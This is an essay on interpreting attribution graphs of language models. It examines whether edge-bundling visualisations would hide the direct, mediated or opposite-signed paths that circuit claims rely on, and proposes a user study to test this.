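*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that suppressing the "Dallas" features reduced the "Texas" and "say Austin" features to 0% of their original activity but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected. The model's most likely answers were then Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). It still named a state capital but no longer the right one, as expected from the graph. When the researchers instead suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt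 about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They multiplied the activity of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This is good evidence that both models use something like a representation of the state to choose the capital. But such large changes push the features far beyond their normal activity, so they provide little evidence of how much the Texas route contributed to the original answer.

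Measuring that contribution requires a test that separates the routes. In the invented example, "say Austin" has a total input of 10, with 6 from "Texas" and 1 directly from "Dallas", and "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas". If every feature responds in proportion to its input, switching off "Dallas" removes the direct 1 and 80% of the 6, leaving 4.2. Switching off "Dallas" while holding "Texas" at its original level removes only the direct 1, leaving 9. The difference of 4.8 is the effect that passes through "Texas". Suppressing "Dallas" alone does not separate the routes, and neither does swapping the state.

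Path patching is an established way to test a single route. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as one about Dallas and one about Oakland. They then rerun the first prompt, replacing the signal along one path with the signal from the second prompt and leaving all other paths unchanged. If the model's output changes, that path affects the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a related method, constrained patching, which changes features and doesn't isolate a path. It works as follows:

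1. Choose a feature and a range of layers, and calculate what the MLPs in that range would output if the feature had a different activity.
2. Fix the MLP outputs at those values throughout the range, so that the change can't set off further changes there.
3. Run the remaining layers normally, with the original attention patterns, and record the later features and the answer.

This method confirms some things that are true by construction. If a graph has a path from A to B to C, suppressing A is almost certain to change B as predicted, because the edge from A to B comes from the same calculation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the effect on C and on the output as the real test.

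To check their graphs more broadly, the researchers took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature in turn, and recorded how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graphs predicted was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. This is a fairly strong result for total influence, but it doesn't test individual routes, because the prediction adds up all the paths between two features. It also doesn't test the signs of the effects, because the researchers compared only their sizes.

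The evidence for a path of six steps is likely to be weaker than the evidence for a path of two, even though a diagram can draw both equally clearly. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction). The differences grew substantially over later layers.

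### Making circuits sparser

Graphs with fewer edges would need less bundling, and one way to get them is to train the transcoder so that fewer features are active. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared this with pruning on GPT-2, an older language model, and found that combining the two works best. They recommend training the transcoder to have about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning to that size. Graphs from sparser transcoders therefore still need pruning, which leaves doubt about the edges it removes.

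Another way is to make the model itself sparse. Neuronpedia hosts a viewer for a weight-sparse transformer from OpenAI, in which most connections between parts have a weight of zero. A missing edge is much better evidence that two parts aren't directly connected if its weight is zero than if it fell below a pruning threshold. But this approach requires training a special model, whose circuits may differ from those of ordinary models.

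Grouping nodes already removes much of the clutter from published figures. The simplified Dallas diagram has only six supernodes besides the prompt and the answer, few enough to draw every arrow separately. Bundling would be more useful earlier, when a researcher is looking at the pruned graph and hasn't yet decided which nodes to group. Even a graph with 55 nodes, as in the acronym example, could have up to 1,485 edges, several times the 200 or 300 at which Yoghourdjian and colleagues' participants began to fail with straight lines.

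Better graphs would also have to work for more prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are drawn from those successes.

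## Would bundling hide the paths that a circuit claim depends on?

Bundling would probably hide the paths that a circuit claim depends on from a reader who has only a fully bundled picture. This is an inference from how bundling methods work and from two programs that merge lines in other diagrams of neural networks. Nobody appears to have published a bundled drawing of a transformer circuit or tested one on readers.

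### The nearest precedents

The closest example is CNNVis, which Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) describe in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The program draws an image-recognition network in layers, with a node for each cluster of similar neurons and bundled connections between layers. The researchers developed it over a year with six deep learning experts, three of whom co-wrote the paper.

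They first tried two methods that bundle edges by their position on the page. The experts said this reduced clutter somewhat but did not help their analysis, because it did not group edges with similar weights. The experts cared most about large weights, positive or negative, because these mark the inputs with the most impact.

Positive and negative weights can also cancel out. To draw one edge between two clusters, the program has to combine the weights of many connections. If half of them are +0.8 and half are −0.8, the average is zero, and a strong link seems to be missing. Liu and colleagues therefore averaged the positive and negative weights separately and drew the two averages as a green curve and a red one.

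Their final method takes the largest remaining weight, ignoring its sign, and finds the other edges of the same sign whose weights are within a chosen tolerance of it. Among these edges, it looks for sets in which every input cluster connects to every output cluster, and bundles each set. It repeats this with the remaining edges until the largest weight falls below a threshold. The evidence for this method is case studies and comments from the experts, so we don't know how accurately people read the bundles.

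In the other precedent, *Towards Efficient Visual Simplification of Computational Graphs in Deep Neural Networks*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2022) drew BERT, an early transformer language model, as a graph of 5,698 nodes and 7,340 edges. The nodes are mathematical operations and the data they use, so the graph shows how the parts of the whole model are connected but not which features produced a particular answer.

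Pan and colleagues rejected classical edge bundling because it could make connections ambiguous. Their program hides some edges, stacks repeated parts of the model and lets the remaining edges share stretches of line. In one view, it reduced 6,353 edges to 74. But they found that shared lines could be ambiguous too. When four sources and two targets share lines, users can't tell from the drawing whether a given source connects to a given target and have to point at the nodes to find out.

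### Two circuits with the same picture

Losing track of one edge in a circuit can reverse the explanation. Suppose features a and b feed features m and n, which feed the output. Each unit of activity in m raises the output by 1, and each unit in n lowers it by 1. There are no other inputs, and every feature responds in proportion to what it receives.

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
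| Edges from a and b | a to m, b to n | a to n, b to m |
| Value of each of these edges | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Output | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| Output after removing a | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Removing node a lowers the output by 0.8 in the first circuit and raises it by 0.8 in the second. If a program fully bundles the edges from nodes a and b, the two drawings are identical, and a reader can't tell whether node a supports or opposes the answer.

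Thickness and colour, which sometimes help readers follow edges through a bundle, don't help here. Every strand has a value of 0.8, so they are all equally thick. Colouring edges by sign doesn't help either, because the edges from a and b are positive in both circuits. The bundle hides whether a's route goes through m or n, which determines the sign of a's effect on the output.

The influence score that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning can't separate the circuits either. Because it ignores signs, a scores 0.5 in both.

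### What each bundling method would do to a circuit

Force-directed bundling would merge these edges because of where they are on the page. If a and b are 1 unit apart, with m and n 10 units directly above them, the two edges in the first circuit are parallel and have a compatibility score of 0.91. In the second circuit, they cross at a narrow angle and score 0.98. Both scores are close to the maximum of 1, so the edges attract each other strongly in either case. None of the four measures behind the score uses an edge's weight or sign. A programmer could add a measure that keeps positive and negative edges apart, but it would not separate these two because both are positive.

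In a larger graph, the same thing would happen between any two columns or rows of features. If the layout arranges features by word and layer, many edges from one word to another will run side by side. The resulting bundle shows that the model moves information between those words, which may be useful, but the bundled edges can have quite different roles.

Hierarchical bundling can use more meaningful groups than bundling by position. If the tree is made of supernodes, the groups of features with similar roles from the previous section, a thick bundle shows that one group has many connections to another. This is much closer to how researchers describe a circuit. If the tree is made of layers, a bundle shows only that one layer has many connections to a later one, which is true of most layers.

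Even with supernodes, features have to be grouped correctly. Features in one supernode should affect later nodes in the same direction, so m and n would belong in different groups. If a and b share a group, their edges still run together near it before dividing towards m and n, and when bundling is at full strength, a reader can't tell which edge takes which branch. Automated grouping could make this worse. The method in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* doesn't use the features' layers, their positions in the prompt or how influence flows between them, so it might put features with opposite effects in one group.

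Edge-path bundling is a poor choice for claims about direct and mediated effects. It bends an edge only to follow another path between the same two nodes. The only edges it would bend are therefore direct effects between nodes that a mediated path also connects, and exempting them would leave nothing to bundle.

In the Dallas example, suppose "Dallas" is at (0, 0), "Texas" at (2, 4) and "say Austin" at (0, 8). The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is 8 units long, and the route through "Texas" is only 12% longer. With the usual settings, the program would bend the direct edge towards "Texas". At full strength, the direct edge would become indistinguishable from the two-step route, and the drawing would be consistent with a model that reaches the answer only through "Texas".

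The program also chooses paths by their distance on the page, so it could draw a strong direct effect along a chain of very weak ones. The smooth curves in *Edge-Path Bundling* might leave a small gap between the direct edge and the nodes along the chain, but a reader would have to notice that gap to tell a direct effect from one that passes through those nodes.

Confluent drawing, which merges only complete groups of edges, would leave a–m and b–n separate. Its weakness for circuits is that it treats each edge as either present or absent, while edges in an attribution graph have signed weights.

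Ameisen and colleagues provide a real example of the problem. They gave a small model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it answered "basketball" with 65% confidence. One set of features, which promotes sports in general, raises both "basketball" and "football". Another set, related to basketball, raises "basketball" and lowers "football". Together they have four edges to the two answers:

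| From | To "basketball" | To "football" |
|---|---|---|
| "Say a sport" features | positive | positive |
| Basketball features | positive | negative |

All four edges exist, so a confluent drawing can merge them. Every connection it implies is real, but the merged trunk doesn't show that one of the four edges has a negative effect on its target. If the signs are hidden, the drawing fits 16 different patterns of positive and negative edges. The program could avoid this by bundling positive and negative edges separately, but it would lose most of the benefit of merging because the three positive edges don't form a complete group.

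Weights cause trouble even when all the signs are the same. Suppose features P and Q both feed X and Y, and the thickness of each strand shows the total weight passing through it. These two circuits look identical:

| Circuit | P to X | P to Y | Q to X | Q to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In both circuits, the strands at P, Q, X and Y total 9, 3, 8 and 4, respectively. But Q contributes mainly to X in the first circuit and mainly to Y in the second. The drawing correctly shows which edges exist, but it can't support a claim about which route matters more.

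The method in CNNVis would do better on all of these examples, because it only bundles edges that form a complete group and have similar weights of the same sign. It would leave the edges from a and b unbundled, and it wouldn't merge the negative edge to "football" with the others. If the tolerance is 0.1, a reader knows that any two weights in a bundle differ by less than 0.1. But the method may find little to bundle in a graph with widely varying weights. Liu and colleagues also hide edges with small weights by default, so a missing edge in the default view wouldn't show that no direct edge exists.

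### Would it matter to a researcher?

An interpretability researcher could reply that nobody should base a claim on the picture. The program stores the source, target and value of every edge, and researchers check their claims by changing features in the model. In the example with a and b, looking up one edge or suppressing a on its own would settle the question.

This is a good defence of the finished claim if someone runs the right test, but researchers often change a whole supernode at once. If they suppress a and b together, both m and n fall to zero and the output stays at zero, whichever circuit is the real one. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own checks as very coarse, since they usually change several features together, look at the direction of the effects and use the layer where the effect is largest. The predictions from their graphs are much more detailed than such tests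 can check.

The picture also affects which tests people think of running, so a false connection is easier to catch than a missed one, as with the interaction techniques described earlier. A researcher who believes that a goes to m will probably suppress a, see the output rise and discover the mistake. But a researcher who doesn't notice the direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" has no particular reason to hold "Texas" constant and check for a remaining effect.

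Another reply is that circuit diagrams already leave out paths before anyone bundles them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, describes graphs that include only the 7,500 most influential features even before pruning, partly because larger graphs use too much memory. Ameisen and colleagues write that grouping features by hand "likely loses information".

Grouping can cause the same confusion as bundling. To calculate an edge between two supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues add up the edges from the source group to each target feature, then take a weighted average over the targets. If a and b form one supernode, m and n each receive the same input from it in both circuits, so the two simplified graphs are identical even though every line in them is separate.

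So the diagram would already be incomplete before bundling. But what bundling hides is harder to notice than what grouping hides. When a and b are in the same box, a reader can see that the diagram gives no information about a alone. In a bundled drawing, a still has its own node and line, and a reader may follow that line to the wrong place. Pruning is arguably worse than either, because a missing edge leaves no trace.

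A third reply is that the unbundled graph may be just as hard to read. This is clearly true of a pruned graph that still has tens of thousands of edges. Bundling can hardly make those edges harder to trace, and it may make the main groups visible.

The reply is much weaker for small published diagrams such as the simplified Dallas graph, where bundling would save little space and could hide the main finding. The difficult cases are mid-sized diagrams with perhaps fifty to a few hundred edges, where people can still trace some paths but the clutter makes bundling tempting.

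### Where a bundled view could be useful

For a first look at a large pruned graph, it would be best to bundle edges by the supernodes they connect, keeping positive and negative edges apart. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for making attribution graphs, already lets users define clusters of features, connect them and change a whole cluster at once. Bundles between such clusters would match the units people work with.

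Positive and negative edges are easy to keep apart. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, 2025) splits a graph with positive and negative weights into two layers that a program can analyse together. An edge in that graph means that two inputs tend to contribute jointly to predictions, not that one influences the other, but the same split would work for a circuit. The edges from a and b have the same sign, so keeping them apart requires a second rule. Edges should merge only if their targets are in the same supernode, and m and n should be in different supernodes.

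Bundling can also make opacity misleading. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and displaying circuits, edges with higher scores are more opaque, and a slider hides edges that score below a chosen threshold. This works for separate lines, but in a bundle, many weak edges can overlap and look like one very strong edge. Negative edges would darken the bundle as much as positive ones, even though the two effects might cancel out. Labeling the bundle with separate positive and negative totals would be safer.

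Other kinds of diagram can also give an overview. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) uses a Sankey diagram, in which bands show the flow of information between parts of a transformer at different layers. Readers wouldn't expect to find a single feature's edge in such a band, so it is less likely to mislead them than a bundled drawing. Bundling is worth the extra risk only if the researcher benefits from seeing individual features in the same view.

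Once a researcher has chosen a mechanism to investigate, its edges should be drawn separately. These include every edge named in the claim, any direct edge that runs alongside a mediated route, and any edge whose sign differs from its neighbours'. In the existing viewer for attribution graphs, the pane that shows only the nodes a user has pinned would suit this. Pan and colleagues' program also has a helpful mode that highlights the paths between a start node and an end node picked by the user. A version for circuits should highlight direct and mediated paths in different colours, with a sign and a number on each edge.

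Readers can't hover over an edge to trace it in a paper's figure, so the safest choice is to draw each edge the claim depends on separately and put the bundled overview in the background or an appendix. A link to the full list of edges would let readers check the rest.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test whether bundling hides these paths by showing people the same circuits in different drawings and asking questions with known answers. Pan and colleagues' study is a useful starting point. They recruited 24 engineers and graduate students who averaged about two and a half years of deep learning experience. Half used the new program and half used TensorBoard, an existing viewer, and the task order varied between participants.

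People using the new program were significantly more accurate on two of the four tasks: estimating how many layers a model had and checking whether a diagram matched some code. They were not significantly more accurate at working out which of two operations came first, the task closest to tracing a path. The programs differed in layout, speed and interaction as well as in how they drew edges, so the study can't isolate the effect of merging lines. Pan and colleagues also report using a paired test, which is meant for comparing two results from the same person, although each participant used only one program.

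A circuit experiment should keep the nodes, labels and edges the same and change only the display:

| Display | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Straight lines | The baseline |
| Force-directed bundling | Merges edges by position |
| Hierarchical bundling by supernode | Merges edges by group |
| Edge-path bundling | May hide direct effects |
| Bundling by sign and weight, as in CNNVis | Should preserve the most information |
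| Sortable list of edges, with no drawing | Shows whether people need a drawing at all |

Half of the participants would be able to highlight a node's edges in the drawings, and the other half would see static pictures. Everyone would use all six displays in varying order, with different circuits so that nobody could answer from memory. The circuits should come from real prompts and have about 50, 200 or 1,000 edges, because how much bundling hinders people probably depends on how well they can read the straight lines.

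Some of the circuits should come in pairs like the two in the example. Researchers could make a pair by swapping the targets of two equal-weight edges in a real graph, so that the bundled drawing hardly changes but one feature's effect on the output reverses. Each participant would see both versions at different times. Anyone who gave the same answer for both must have been guessing or relying on the labels, so the labels should be neutral in these trials.

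For each display, participants would answer two overview questions, such as which two supernodes have the strongest connection, and six questions about paths:

- Does this feature affect the answer directly, through another feature, or both ways? (two questions)
- Would removing this feature raise or lower the answer's score? (two questions)
- Which of these two routes contributes more? (two questions)

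Participants should be able to answer "can't tell" throughout, to separate those who notice that a drawing is ambiguous from those who confidently follow a false path. The second group is more worrying. The researchers should also record how long people take, how confident they are and which edges they look up. They could calculate each drawing's ambiguity score to compare the results with standard measures and check whether the score predicts mistakes, which Wallinger and Kobourov list as an open question.

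If the answers were independent, about 138 per display would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 65%. With six path questions each, 24 people would give 144 answers. Since only half of the participants would have highlighting, the experiment would need at least 48 people. More would be preferable, because answers from the same person are not fully independent. It may be hard to find that many people who work with attribution graphs, but graduate students in machine learning could take part after some training.

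A final task should be closer to real research. Participants would get a new circuit, write a short explanation of how it produces the answer, and choose one feature to suppress to test that explanation. They would predict the result before the researchers ran the test on the model. This would show whether people who misread a bundled drawing choose tests that reveal their mistakes.

The researchers should decide in advance what would count against bundling. If people did worse on the path questions with static bundles but equally well once they could highlight edges, bundling would be acceptable in an interactive viewer and risky in print. If they still did worse with highlighting, or if their mistaken explanations usually passed the test they chose, bundling would be a poor way to study circuits. If people did better on the path questions with the plain list of edges than with any drawing,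 researchers could use bundles for the overview and the list for following paths.
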